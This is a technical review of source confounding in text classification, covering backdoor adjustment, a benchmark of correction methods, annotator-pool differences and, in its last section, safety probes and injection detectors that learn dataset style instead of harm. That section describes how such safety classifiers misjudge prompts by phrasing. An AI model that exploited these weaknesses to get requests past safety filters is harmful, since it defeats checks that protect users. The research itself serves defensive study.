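Backdoor adjustment therefore uses the same mix of sources for every text, whatever its style. Suppose hospitals A and B send notes instead of X-rays, and a certain phrase is as informative as the shadow was. For a note with the phrase, a model that is given the hospital again predicts 67% at A and 14% at B. Backdoor adjustment predicts 40% for every note with the phrase and 14% for every note without it, whichever hospital sent the note.

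This works only if the model attributes the difference between the hospitals to the added input and not to the wording of the notes. Landeiro and Culotta used logistic regression, which gives each word a weight, and penalised the squares of the weights to prevent overfitting. This penalty is smaller when an effect is spread over many inputs than when it is concentrated in one. Suppose 20 words appear in every note from A and in none from B, and two inputs with values of 0 or 1 represent the source. The source inputs will account for only 9% of the difference between the hospitals and the words for the other 91%, so averaging over the source inputs will remove very little of the difference.

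To fix this, Landeiro and Culotta used values of 0 and 10 instead. The source inputs then need only a tenth of the weight to have the same effect, so their penalty is a hundredth as large. In the example, the source inputs now account for 91% of the difference and the words for 9%.

In one test, models predicted whether 6,000 Twitter users lived in New York or Los Angeles from their tweets. Gender stood in for the source, and choosing which users to include created a correlation between gender and city. When 90% of the New Yorkers in the training data were men, the ordinary model gave some weight to words such as "makeup" and "bestie". Backdoor adjustment pushed those weights almost to zero while keeping substantial weights on words such as "brooklyn" and "dodgers". When the correlation changed greatly between training and testing, the adjusted model was about 20 percentage points more accurate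 than the ordinary one. When the correlation stayed the same, it was at most about two points less accurate.

Discarding users until gender and city were independent worked just as well under large changes. The same approach was about ten points less accurate than the other methods at telling positive film reviews from negative ones, where the confounder was whether the film was a horror film. Only 5% of the positive reviews were of horror films, so discarding reviews to balance the data left little to train on.

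Predicting a speaker's party from Canadian parliamentary speeches was a harder test because all the Liberals in the training data belonged to the governing party and all the Conservatives were in opposition. By the time of the test speeches, the Conservatives were in power. When Landeiro and Culotta added five speakers from the later parliament to the training data, discarding data beat every other method by 5 to 15 points. Backdoor adjustment did better than discarding data once they had added 58 speakers.

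The correlation between a label and a confounder can also change without researchers changing it. In *Robust Text Classification under Confounding Shift*, Landeiro and Culotta (2018) predicted the party of members of the US Congress from their tweets, with the topic (healthcare or other) as the confounder. They trained on tweets from late 2013 and tested on later ones, up to August 2016. The correlation between party and topic differed by as much as 0.4 between training and test sets. At that difference, the ordinary model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.64, compared with 0.785 when the correlation had not changed. The adjusted model scored about eight points higher than the ordinary one.

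Adjusting for a confounder can make predictions slightly worse when the confounder is hard to identify from the text. In the same paper, this happened when adjusting for reviewers' gender to predict whether Yelp reviews were positive. A classifier trained to identify gender from the reviews reached an F1 score of only 0.64, so there was little confounding to remove, and the extra inputs encouraged overfitting.

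### Notes from two institutions

Ding and colleagues tested backdoor adjustment on SHAC, where the confounder was the data source itself. Washington had the higher positive rate in training, and they varied the positive rates at both sources in the test sets. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), another measure of ranking quality, where 1 is perfect.

They first represented each note by the words it contained. As more of the positive notes came from MIMIC, the ordinary model's AUPRC fell, while the adjusted model's stayed between 0.90 and 0.94 and ended up 0.02 to 0.04 higher. When more of the positive notes came from Washington, the ordinary model was ahead by 0.01 to 0.02. The adjusted model would be expected to do worse in this case, because the shift strengthens the association between source and label found in training and makes the source a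 more useful cue.

They then replaced the lists of words with Sentence-BERT, a language model that converts each note into 384 numbers. The advantage of adjustment grew to between 0.04 and 0.06 at the largest shifts towards MIMIC, but the adjusted model was less stable than with lists of words. One possible reason is that each of the 384 numbers mixes style with content, so the regression can no longer shrink the weights of individual words that reveal the source.

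### Reversing the base rates

These linear classifiers are simpler than a fine-tuned language model. *Building Robust Text Classification Models under Provenance Shift* (Ding, 2024) distinguishes corrections that remove the link between source and label from corrections that stop a model from detecting each source's language. Tan and colleagues compared both kinds in a benchmark called DeconDTN, using BERT, a language model that is small by current standards.

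They measured the difference in base rates by a ratio:

α = P(positive | source 1) / P(positive | source 0)

They report the base-10 logarithm of α, the ratio of the rates, which is zero when the rates are equal and changes sign when the sources swap rates. Hospitals A and B have an α of 8, or 0.9 on the logarithmic scale. How much a model can gain from knowing the source also depends on the rates themselves. Rates of 80% and 20% have the same α as rates of 2% and 0.5%, but if the sources are the same size, a predictor that uses only the source has an AUC of 0.80 in the first case and 0.65 in the second.

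Tan and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by fixing the overall frequencies. In every training and test set, half the examples were positive and half came from each source. They trained at a log α of −0.6, a ratio of about 1 to 4, so 20% of the examples from one source were positive and 80% of those from the other. They tested at values from −1 to 1, and their main test, at 0.6, reversed the training ratio.

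The benchmark has three datasets with real differences in source:

- **SHAC**, with the same task of detecting drug abuse (2,162 notes after sampling).
- **MIMIC-Location**, in which the model predicts death in hospital from notes written in the first 48 hours of a stay. The sources are emergency-room admissions and other routes, such as a doctor's referral (1,697 examples).
- **HateSpeech**, which combines posts from a white supremacist forum with text created for research (6,996 examples).

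### Why internal accuracy did not help

Tan and colleagues report worst-group accuracy, but their groups appear to be the two sources rather than the four combinations of source and label that Compton and colleagues used for X-rays. Reversing the base rates changes only how many examples fall into each combination, so a fixed model's accuracy within each should stay about the same, but the benchmark's scores changed a great deal.

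Consider a model that leans on the source. At the source with 80% positives in training, it gets 95% of the positive examples right and 60% of the negative ones. At the other source, it gets 60% of the positives and 95% of the negatives right. Its accuracy at each source is then:

accuracy = 0.60 + 0.35 × (current positive rate at the source that had 80%)

On test data like the training data, the model that uses the source scores 88% at both sources. When the label rates are reversed, it scores 67% at both, although it treats each combination of source and label exactly as before. Another model might get 88% of every combination right without using the source. It would score 88% on both tests, so internal accuracy, which is measured only on the first test, cannot distinguish the two models.

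The results for ordinary training are consistent with this. Across five runs with different random seeds, internal accuracy did not reliably predict accuracy on the reversed test. By contrast, when Tan and colleagues held a trained model fixed and varied the test set, its worst-group accuracy was roughly linear in log α, with R² values (the share of variation explained) of 0.86, 0.94 and 0.97 on the three datasets.

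Much of that fit is arithmetic, because a fixed model's accuracy at a source changes linearly with the positive rate there, as the formula shows, and the benchmark's fixed totals make that rate nearly linear in log α over the range tested. The slope is more informative than the fit, because a flat line means the model is not relying on the source. Tan and colleagues suggest measuring the slope before deployment, then monitoring α in new data to estimate current accuracy. Monitoring α would require labels for some of the new data, and the estimate would miss any drop caused by changes in the texts themselves.

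Stopping training earlier did not help either. Tan and colleagues saved ten checkpoints during each run. On test data with the training ratio, worst-group accuracy was high from the beginning. On reversed data, it rose slowly or fell as training continued. Even the checkpoint that did best on the reversed test, which a developer could not normally identify, fell well short of the internal score. The models seem to have picked up the source cue so early that no checkpoint had learned the task but not the cue.

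### Which training methods helped

The table gives average worst-group accuracy on the reversed test, where a model that used only the source would score 0.20 and random guessing would score 0.50. The last column gives results from the same experiment on three other datasets, with an attribute in place of the source: the patient's sex, whether a comment mentioned Black people, or whether a passage came from fiction.

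| Method | How it works | Source datasets | Attribute datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Minimises average error | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Downsampling | Discards examples until label and source are independent | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Upsampling | Repeats examples to the same end | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| LISA | Blends pairs of examples that share a label or a source, but not both | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| DFR | Trains as usual, then refits the last layer on balanced data | 0.60 | 0.52 |
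| IRM | Seeks features for which one final classifier is best at every source | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| MMD | Penalises differences between the sources' features | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| CORAL | Does the same, using simpler statistics | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| JTT | Retrains with extra weight on examples that a first model got wrong | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| GroupDRO | Concentrates on the source with the highest error | 0.57 | 0.38 |
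| DANN | Trains features to defeat a second network that tries to identify the source | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| CDANN | Does the same, but also gives the second network the label | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Fish | Favours updates that help at both sources | 0.56 | 0.37 |

Five more methods scored between 0.56 and 0.58 on the source datasets. The best methods all balance the data in some way, including DFR in its final step and LISA through its choice of pairs. On SHAC, where ordinary training already scored 0.83, balancing raised the score to 0.87, and CDANN, JTT and LISA did equally well. Balancing helped more on HateSpeech, where downsampling raised the score from 0.51 to 0.61. On MIMIC-Location, the score was still worse than chance after downsampling raised it from 0.37 to 0.47.

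Most of the improvement from downsampling came from comparing texts across sources more fairly. On the reversed tests, downsampling raised the average AUPRC for the pooled data from 0.69 to 0.76. But it did not make the model any better at telling positive from negative texts within a source, where the average AUPRC was 0.73, compared with 0.74 for ordinary training.

The comparison may be unfair to methods with an adjustable penalty. Tan and colleagues chose each method's settings by its worst-group accuracy on validation data with the same 1-to-4 ratio as the training data. Using the source raises accuracy on such data, so choosing settings this way would tend to rule out a penalty strong enough to keep the model from using the source. A fairer search would vary the ratio in the validation data as well. Landeiro and Culotta did this to choose the strength of backdoor adjustment. They resampled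 the training data to create many different correlations, then picked the setting whose scores were high and steady.

DANN, MMD and CORAL push the features to look alike at both sources regardless of the label, so when base rates differ they also penalise features that do predict the label. CDANN takes the label into account but did no better on the source datasets, so this problem cannot be the whole explanation.

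### Backdoor adjustment's own scores

Tan and colleagues recommend trying backdoor adjustment when a model's accuracy falls steeply as α changes. But they left it out of their main comparison because it did worse than the other methods and, they say, isn't meant for networks in which training adjusts every layer. Their appendix gives its scores on the reversed test for five of the six datasets, using default settings. They also ran ordinary training with default settings in a separate check.

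| Dataset | Ordinary training, tuned | Ordinary training, default | Backdoor adjustment, default |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAC (drug abuse) | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| HateSpeech | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Deaths in hospital, by sex | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Logical relations between sentences, by genre | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Online comments, by mention of Black people | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.38 |

Backdoor adjustment improved results on two datasets, made them much worse on two, and had little effect on the fifth. A lack of tuning cannot explain its poor result on SHAC, because ordinary training scored 0.85 there without tuning. Ding and colleagues had found that the method helped on SHAC, but they applied it to a logistic regression with fixed text features. The method uses larger values for the added source input, and this may fail with a network that can change its own features, because the network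 can make the cues to the source in the text as strong as that input.

The evidence therefore supports backdoor adjustment for linear classifiers but not for fully trained language models. Tan and colleagues also recommend DAPPER, a method from Ding's dissertation, but did not include it in the benchmark. For a network like BERT, balancing the data has much better support.

### More sources, and sources nobody recorded

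All the benchmark's results are for two sources of equal size with yes-or-no labels, where half the examples are positive. A rare diagnosis spread over a dozen hospitals would be a harder test, especially for downsampling. Tan and colleagues also trained with the ratio in only one direction. They advise developers to simulate both directions, because one source's texts may be harder to classify than the other's.

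Balancing and backdoor adjustment also require knowing the source of every training example. Hospitals usually record it, but a public text collection merged from older ones may not. Landeiro and Culotta (2017), in *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints*, tested the effect of errors in the records. With correct records of Twitter users' gender, backdoor adjustment raised the F1 score from 0.79 to 0.85 after the correlation between gender and city weakened. The gain shrank quickly as they assigned more users the wrong gender. With 20% wrong, the F1 score varied more than twice as much as with correct records.

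Errors in the recorded group do so much damage because the adjustment then accounts for only part of the correlation between group and label. The model can still exploit all of it, since the text reveals the true group. If the two groups are equally large and 20% of the group records are wrong at random, the measured correlation is only 60% of the true one.

When there are no records of the group, Landeiro and Culotta train a separate classifier to predict it from the text. They use the classifier's error rate to estimate the true correlation between group and label, then change some of the predicted groups until the correlation in the training data matches that estimate. In some settings, backdoor adjustment worked about as well with these corrected predictions as with the true groups.

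## Annotator pools and crowdworker cohorts

The people who label a text can be a source too. Suppose a company hires two pools of annotators to mark comments as toxic or not, and each pool labels 10,000 comments. Pool 1 marks 30% of its comments toxic, and pool 2 marks 15%.

If the company assigned the comments at random, both pools saw the same mixture, so the gap must come from the annotators, with pool 1 counting more kinds of comments as toxic. But the text of a comment doesn't indicate which pool labelled it, so a model trained on the text can't use the pool to predict the label and learns the average of the two standards. A comment that 60% of pool 1 and 20% of pool 2 would call toxic gets a score of about 40%.

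Suppose pool 1 received posts from a gaming forum and pool 2 received comments on news articles. The model can tell the pools apart by writing style, so it learns to associate forum style with toxicity, even if the forum posts are no more toxic than the news comments. A model that recognised only the style would have an AUC of 0.61, by the formula used for hospitals A and B.

The first situation is a difference in labelling standards, and only the second is source confounding. They can occur together, because different standards can produce the gap in label rates that the model then uses. In the causal graph X ← Z → Y, random assignment removes the arrow from source (Z) to input (X). The company then does not need to equalise the label rates, and doing so would do some harm.

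### How much rater groups differ on the same texts

To measure a difference in standards, researchers need people from different groups to label the same texts. Liu, Thekinen and colleagues (2021) did this in *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing*, using Wikipedia comments that each had labels from about ten people. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) instead varied the labelling form in *Annotation Sensitivity*. They randomly assigned 917 people to five versions of the form and collected three labels per version for each of 3,000 tweets.

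| Groups that labelled the same texts | Label | Share marked positive | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native and non-native English speakers | Toxic | 16.9% and 11.8% | Liu and colleagues |
| Native and non-native English speakers | Aggressive | 23.2% and 16.1% | Liu and colleagues |
| Women and men | Toxic | 16.4% and 12.1% | Liu and colleagues |
| People over 30 and under 30 | Toxic | 15.1% and 12.5% | Liu and colleagues |
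| People who judged all their tweets for hate speech first, and people who answered both questions on one screen | Hate speech | 33.5% and 26.8% | Kern and colleagues |

The rates don't show which group is right. Non-native speakers may be more tolerant of insults, or they may miss some of them.

A group that is strict on one task may be lenient on another. Older annotators marked more of the Wikipedia comments as toxic, but in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, a 2023 analysis of chatbot safety ratings, younger raters were more likely to call a conversation unsafe. A developer therefore can't use the same age adjustment for every task.

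Experts and crowdworkers can differ by much more. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 104 Americans rate the same 350 conversations, in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into giving unsafe answers. In-house safety experts rated them too. The experts disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of the conversations: 30% were called unsafe only by the experts and 4% only by the crowd, so the experts' unsafe rate was 26 percentage points higher. Taking a majority vote probably widened the gap, since it discards the views of any minority who saw a problem. Even so, a developer who sent one topic to experts and another to a crowd could easily create a large difference in label rates.

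In the form experiment, standards differed between versions of the form, but the text gave no clue to the source. Kern and colleagues trained a separate language model on the labels from each version. The models did no better on labels from their own version than on labels from the others. Their predictions also agreed with each other more than the labels did. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement between versions was 0.48 to 0.60 for the majority hate-speech labels and 0.75 to 0.84 for the models' predictions. Much of the disagreement between labels was probably noise from having only three annotators per tweet, which training averaged out.

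### What filtering does to the standard

Developers often drop annotators who seem unreliable. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found that this can make the remaining pool stricter. They used *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which 100 Americans rated how harmful it would be to answer various prompts, on a 100-point scale. For each annotator, they divided the variation in ratings among prompts on one theme, such as self-harm, by the variation among randomly chosen prompts, and treated a low ratio as a sign of consistency. The more consistent half of the annotators gave ratings 13 points higher on average than the other half.

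The paper's best-known result is its report that filtering out inconsistent annotators flipped the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. The appendix describes a simulation that drew five annotators per prompt and labeled the prompt harmful if most rated it above 50. Compared with drawing from all annotators, drawing only from the consistent half changed the label for 17 prompts, and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it for 11. The 18.6% appears to be the sum of these two counts (28 of about 150 prompts). If so, dropping the inconsistent annotators flipped about 11% of labels, which is still a lot for a routine quality check.

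The filter may not keep the better annotators. Prompts on one theme can range from a question about avoiding a danger to a request for help causing it, and an annotator who rates those two very differently gets a high ratio for a good reason. But some of the inconsistency is hard to defend. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version of the same request.

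Two vendors who recruit the same kinds of people could therefore deliver different label rates because only one of them filters. Collecting more labels from each vendor would not help, because it would only measure each vendor's own rate more precisely. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) makes a similar argument about stress that affects a whole pool, but it proposes tests and has no data yet.

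### Annotators who write the examples

Random assignment can't hide the annotators' identity if they also write the text. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied this with BERT on three datasets in which a few crowdworkers had written most of the examples. OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA consist of multiple-choice questions, and in MNLI a model judges whether one sentence follows from another.

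They first gave the model each writer's identity as an extra input. Next, they trained it to recognise the five most prolific writers from the text alone, and measured its F1 score. Finally, they tested it on writers absent from training and compared the result with that from a random split of the same size.

| Dataset | Examples and writers | Accuracy without and with writer's identity | F1 for recognising prolific writers | Change in accuracy on five groups of unseen writers |
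|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 by 84 | 52.2% and 56.4% | 0.80 for the most prolific | −23.3 to −12.4 points |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 by 132 | 53.6% and 55.3% | 0.76 to 0.91 | −9.5 to +6.5 points |
| MNLI | 402,517 by 380 | 82.9% and 84.5% | Below 0.5 | −4.6 to +2.5 points |

The gain on CommonsenseQA from including the writer's identity could be due to chance. The 23-point drop on OpenBookQA was measured on only about 44 questions, but accuracy fell by at least 12 points for all five groups of writers, and the average drop was about 17 points.

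Geva and colleagues tested whether accuracy was lower on unseen writers because those writers wrote harder examples. For each prolific writer, they moved 10% to 30% of that writer's examples from the test set into training, without enlarging the training set. Accuracy on the writer's remaining test examples rose by 10 to 20 points on the two question sets, which difficulty alone would not explain. Accuracy barely changed on MNLI, so difficulty probably explains most of the differences there.

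These experiments show that writers can be identified from their text and that models can depend on familiar writers. They don't show source confounding in the strict sense, because Geva and colleagues did not compare label rates between writers. If a writer always makes the correct option the longest, a model can use length to pick the answer, but the habit doesn't make any label more common.

Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022), in *Cascading Biases*, looked for habits of this kind. They asked 73 crowdworkers to write 1,225 hard multiple-choice questions about Wikipedia passages, and recorded their time and keystrokes. They scored each worker on signs of mental shortcuts, or heuristics, such as working fast, copying from the passage, or listing the correct answer first. These signs correlated moderately with results on puzzles that test whether people check their first intuition. Models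 given only part of the input, such as the question without the passage, correctly answered a larger share of the questions written by workers who relied heavily on shortcuts.

Shortcuts also affected how well models transferred to other workers' questions. The team used a combined score to identify the third of workers who took the most shortcuts, then trained one model on their questions and another on the same number of questions from randomly chosen workers. On questions by everyone else, the first model was right 83.4% of the time and the second 86.9%.

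Separating the writers in the training and test data did not by itself lower accuracy, which averaged 87.5% across seven comparisons with or without the separation. Malaviya and colleagues say they replicated the earlier drop in accuracy on unseen writers, but these averages don't show one. Listing the correct answer first is the habit closest to a difference in base rates, because it makes "the first option" a more common label for some writers. Training on workers with that habit lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points, which is within the variation between runs.

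### Random assignment, shared items and splits

When annotators only label comments, a company can prevent source confounding by shuffling all the comments before dividing them among the pools. The pools will still disagree, and the model will learn an average weighted by the number of labels each pool supplies. If pool 1 supplies 80% of the labels, the model learns a toxicity rate of 27% instead of 22.5%. The company's staffing decisions therefore affect the labeling standard the model learns, even if unintentionally.

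Assignment must also stay random over time. A pool that joins six months later may see comments on different news events, making it possible to predict the pool from a comment's topic. The same problem can arise with recruitment waves in preference datasets such as PRISM and Community Alignment.

Having every annotator label every example avoids the problem. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, found 47 that did this and 29 that gave each example to only some of the annotators.

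Having both pools label some of the same items is a cheaper way to find out where a gap in label rates comes from. Suppose pool 1 marked 30% of the forum posts toxic and pool 2 marked 15% of the news comments toxic, a gap of 15 points. The company then asks pool 2 to label 400 of the forum posts, and it marks 24% of them toxic. This is 6 points below pool 1's rate for forum posts, so 6 of the 15 points come from the pools' different standards and the other 9 come from the texts. With 400 posts, the 6-point estimate has a standard error of about 3 points at most, so the company might want pool 2 to label more.

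Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, built both remedies into a dataset of 50,070 comments. Each of 11,143 annotators labelled 20 ordinary comments and 6 from a shared reference set. The team sorted the ordinary comments into groups of four that covered the range from supportive to hateful, then distributed the groups at random. Annotators answered ten questions about each comment, and a statistical model separated their standards from the comments' content:

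log-odds of the more hateful answer = hatefulness of the comment − difficulty of the question − severity of the rater − threshold for that answer

The log-odds compare each answer with the next milder one. Severity means how hateful a comment must be before a rater chooses the more hateful answer. If an average rater is equally likely to choose either of two adjacent answers, a rater whose severity is one unit higher will choose the more hateful one 27% of the time. The shared comments make it possible to distinguish a rater with a high threshold from one who happened to see mild comments. Kennedy and colleagues also gave each rater's severity to their language model as an input, so that the model could attribute differences between raters to the raters and not to the text.

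A single severity score per rater may not capture all the ways raters differ. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had language models label comments from the same dataset and used the 70 reference comments to place the models on the human scale. The models differed from people in overall severity, but also in how they used particular questions and treated comments about different identity groups. Across 33 models, more capable models tended to be more severe. A developer who upgrades the labelling model halfway through a dataset could therefore change the label rate. If the topics change at the same time, a model trained on the result could learn to associate topic with label.

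Splitting data by annotator is useful mainly when annotators write the text. It works like preserved-site cross-validation, with writers in place of hospitals. When annotators only label, it is more important to keep all the labels for one comment on the same side of the split. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) describes such a split, with some annotators in both training and test data. This is a fair way to test how well a model predicts familiar annotators' opinions on new texts, but a developer who wants to predict new annotators' opinions has to hold out annotators too.

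### When to model each annotator

A company that knows its pools have different standards can still treat one answer as correct and the differences as errors. Liu and colleagues do this with GroupAnno, a method that estimates how often each annotator catches toxic comments and how often each wrongly flags non-toxic ones. For annotators with few labels, it relies more on the averages for their demographic groups.

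Suppose a classifier gives a comment a 30% chance of being toxic. Annotator A, who catches 90% of toxic comments and wrongly flags 20% of the rest, calls it toxic. Annotator B, who catches 60% and wrongly flags 5%, disagrees. This pair of answers has a probability of 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 if the comment is toxic and 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19 if it isn't. Bayes' rule then gives:

P(toxic) = (0.3 × 0.36) / (0.3 × 0.36 + 0.7 × 0.19) = 0.45

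The method trains the classifier on such estimates, updates the annotators' error rates, and repeats.

This makes sense when there is a correct answer that some people miss. When people understand a comment equally well but disagree about whether it is offensive, there may be no error to remove. In that case it is better to predict each person's answer. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of such methods, describes a common design in which one shared network processes the text and each annotator has a separate final predictor. The survey reports that partial pooling, which uses data from similar annotators to help predict each one's answers, worked best in early work of this kind. On *PluriHarms*, models adapted to individuals predicted harm ratings significantly better than models of the consensus.

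*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for choosing between the two approaches. Annotators review each other's labels, and a statistical model estimates how much their approval depends on the item, the labeller, the reviewer, and the pairing of labeller and reviewer. If the item matters most, some examples are hard for everyone, and one shared answer is reasonable. If the labeller or the pairing matters most, people probably have stable standards of their own. In a related analysis of whether one sentence follows from another, the variance in errors was about six times as large between items as between labellers (0.55 and 0.09). That favours a shared answer for this task, although four labellers are too few to measure differences between people precisely.

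Equalising the pools' label rates is a poor substitute for either approach. In the example of two pools with randomly assigned comments, imagine that both pools consider 15% of the comments toxic, only pool 1 considers another 15% toxic, and neither objects to the remaining 70%. A model trained on all the labels gives the disputed comments a score of 50%, matching the even split between the pools. To bring pool 1's rate down to 15%, the company would have to discard 59% of its toxic labels. The disputed comments would then score 29%, as if most people found them acceptable. Reweighting distorts the score less, giving 45%. Neither method removes a confound, because the pool can't be predicted from a comment's text.

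Modelling each pool separately keeps both views, but someone then has to decide whose standard to apply. It also requires the pools to have labelled the same kinds of text. If pool 1 has labelled only forum posts and pool 2 only news comments, the training data for pool 2's predictor contain no examples of how its members judge forum posts, so the company would have to have pool 2 label some forum posts too.

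## Safety classifiers trained on all-harmful and all-harmless datasets

The two annotator pools in the earlier example had base rates of 30% and 15%, but collections of prompts for AI safety research often have base rates of 100% or 0%. Companies use classifiers to flag harmful prompts, meaning requests for dangerous help or attempts to make a chatbot ignore its instructions. To train one, developers commonly take harmful examples from collections built for testing chatbots and harmless ones from ordinary text such as emails or everyday questions. Each collection has its own style, so a classifier can predict the label by identifying the collection. Pathology centres that supplied slides of only one cancer caused the same problem.

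In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied the simplest version, with one harmful dataset and one harmless one. They trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal state after it has processed a prompt. The probes correctly classified over 98% of new prompts from the same two datasets. They also correctly classified 79% to 95% of harmless prompts from an unfamiliar dataset, but at most 43% of the harmful prompts from each of two unfamiliar datasets.

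Testing on the same datasets cannot show whether such a probe has learned to recognise harm or just the dataset, so Wang and colleagues made harmless versions of the harmful prompts. They had a language model replace the harmful content of each prompt but keep its grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified 63% to 92% of these harmless versions as harmful. After the language model had also reworded them, the probes classified 83% to 100% correctly. The probes had evidently relied on the harmful datasets' typical phrasing, although the rewording may also have fixed some odd sentences that the word swaps produced.

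Researchers still use this design. *When Safety Becomes an Outlier* (2026) describes a probe trained on 300 harmful prompts from one dataset and 300 harmless prompts from another, and warns that the probe may exploit differences in source, topic or phrasing.

### A pool of 17 datasets

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) assembled a much larger pool of about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. Two of the datasets shared a set-up, so Fomin merged them for testing, leaving 17.

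| Datasets | Number | Prompts | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All harmful | 6 | 23,120 | 100% |
| All harmless | 5 | 40,922 | 0% |
| Mixed | 6 | 40,992 | 63% (from 30% to 95%) |

A probe on the language model Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, but 0.912 over all the held-out prompts in a leave-one-source-out test. Across four language models, the AUC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points.

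A classifier trained to identify which dataset a prompt came from was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. It used features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a language model's internal state into many separate features, ideally one for each concept. Accuracy was 89.1% with the unprocessed internal state, which the main probe used.

A probe could have nearly matched the internal score just by recognising which dataset each prompt came from. Given the numbers of harmful and harmless prompts in each dataset, a predictor that ranked every prompt by its dataset's share of harmful prompts would have an AUC of 0.974. Only 2% of the possible pairs of a harmful and a harmless prompt come from the same dataset, so the pooled AUC barely measures whether a probe can tell harmful from harmless prompts within a dataset.

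The probe must have learned something more, however, because it scored higher than 0.984, the most a model could reach by sorting prompts first by dataset. Even if it ranked prompts perfectly within each dataset, such a model would put harmful prompts from mostly harmless datasets below harmless prompts from mostly harmful ones. Zech's X-ray network, by contrast, scored almost exactly what sorting by hospital first would give.

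### Features that depend on one dataset

To look for shortcuts, Fomin trained a linear probe on the sparse autoencoder's features and measured how much each feature's weight depended on any one dataset. The measure, coefficient retention, compares the weight in a probe trained on everything with the weights in probes that each leave out one dataset:

retention = smallest value, over all datasets, of (weight without the dataset / weight with every dataset)

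Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full probe. The weight falls to 0.1 when one particular dataset is left out, but stays between 1.8 and 2.1 when any other single dataset is left out. The feature's retention is 0.1 / 2.0 = 0.05. A negative retention means that leaving out the dataset switches the feature from indicating harm to indicating harmlessness, or the reverse.

Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By that standard, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts for Llama and 22 of 50 for Google's Gemma-3-27B. The count depends a good deal on the cut-off. For Llama, it would be 7 at a cut-off of 0.3 and 28 at 0.7.

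Low retention shows that a feature's weight depends on one dataset, but not why. A feature that detects the dataset's formatting would lose its weight when the dataset was removed, but so would a feature that detects a kind of harm only that dataset covers. The second feature would be useful for a probe to learn.

### Source confounding or ordinary failure to transfer

The single-label datasets did not cause the whole gap, because accuracy also fell on mixed datasets. On five of the six mixed datasets, accuracy was 12.5 points lower on average when the dataset was held out. (Fomin excluded the sixth because 95% of its prompts are harmful. Including it raises the average to 41.1 points.) On one dataset with about equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1%. A classifier that recognised only the dataset would get about 50% right there, so the probe had learned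 to separate harmful from harmless prompts in a way that did not carry over from other datasets, which is an ordinary failure to transfer.

This doesn't rule out confounding from the single-label datasets. A harmless prompt from a new dataset may resemble prompts from an all-harmful one, and the probe will then score it too high. Fomin found that the best cut-off for calling a prompt harmful ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across the held-out datasets, so the probe's scores were not comparable across datasets. The model in the hospital example had a similar problem when it overestimated every patient's risk at the third hospital. A mixed dataset might also combine smaller sources with different base rates. A better test, which Fomin did not run, would train one probe on the mixed datasets alone and another with the single-label datasets added, then compare them on a mixed dataset that neither had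 seen.

Removing the 14 shortcut features only lowered the average AUC on held-out mixed datasets from 0.867 to 0.866, so Fomin sensibly does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. But the test could not have revealed much source confounding, because it measured AUC within one dataset at a time, and a feature that only identifies the dataset cannot affect AUC measured this way. The remaining features could also have supplied the same information.

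Fomin also tried seven corrections. The last column gives the change in average accuracy on held-out datasets.

| Correction | What it does | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting by inverse size | Gives every dataset the same total weight | −1.0 |
| Weighting by inverse square root of size | Goes part of the way towards that | −0.5 |
| Weighting by category | Balances the kinds of harmful prompt | −0.8 |
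| Class balancing | Balances harmful and harmless prompts | −0.1 to 0.0 |
| DANN | Trains features to defeat a classifier that identifies the dataset | +0.4 |
| Subspace projection | Deletes the 16 directions in the internal state that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Removing shortcut features (Gemma) | Deletes the 22 features with low retention | +0.7 |

These failures are weak evidence against source confounding, because none of the weighting schemes makes label and source independent. An all-harmful dataset is still all harmful after weighting by inverse size, and a predictor that used only the source of each example would have an AUC of 0.973, compared with 0.974 before weighting. Balancing classes within each dataset cannot help the 11 datasets that have only one class.

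Deleting 16 random directions changed accuracy by only 0.02 points on average, so the accuracy lost under subspace projection came from the particular directions that identify datasets. Fomin concludes that these directions also carry information about harm, as one would expect when dataset and label nearly coincide. A developer therefore can't delete the information about source without also losing information about harm.

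Other evidence points to ordinary failure to transfer. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, compared 15 publicly released detectors of planted instructions on three benchmarks. Liu set each detector's cut-off separately on each benchmark to raise false alarms on 1% of the harmless examples, so neither the benchmark's base rate nor a general shift in scores could affect the comparison. The detectors' rankings on the different benchmarks still had little in common. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.01 and 0.31. Liu also found that detectors with public training data worked best on inputs in the same form as that data.

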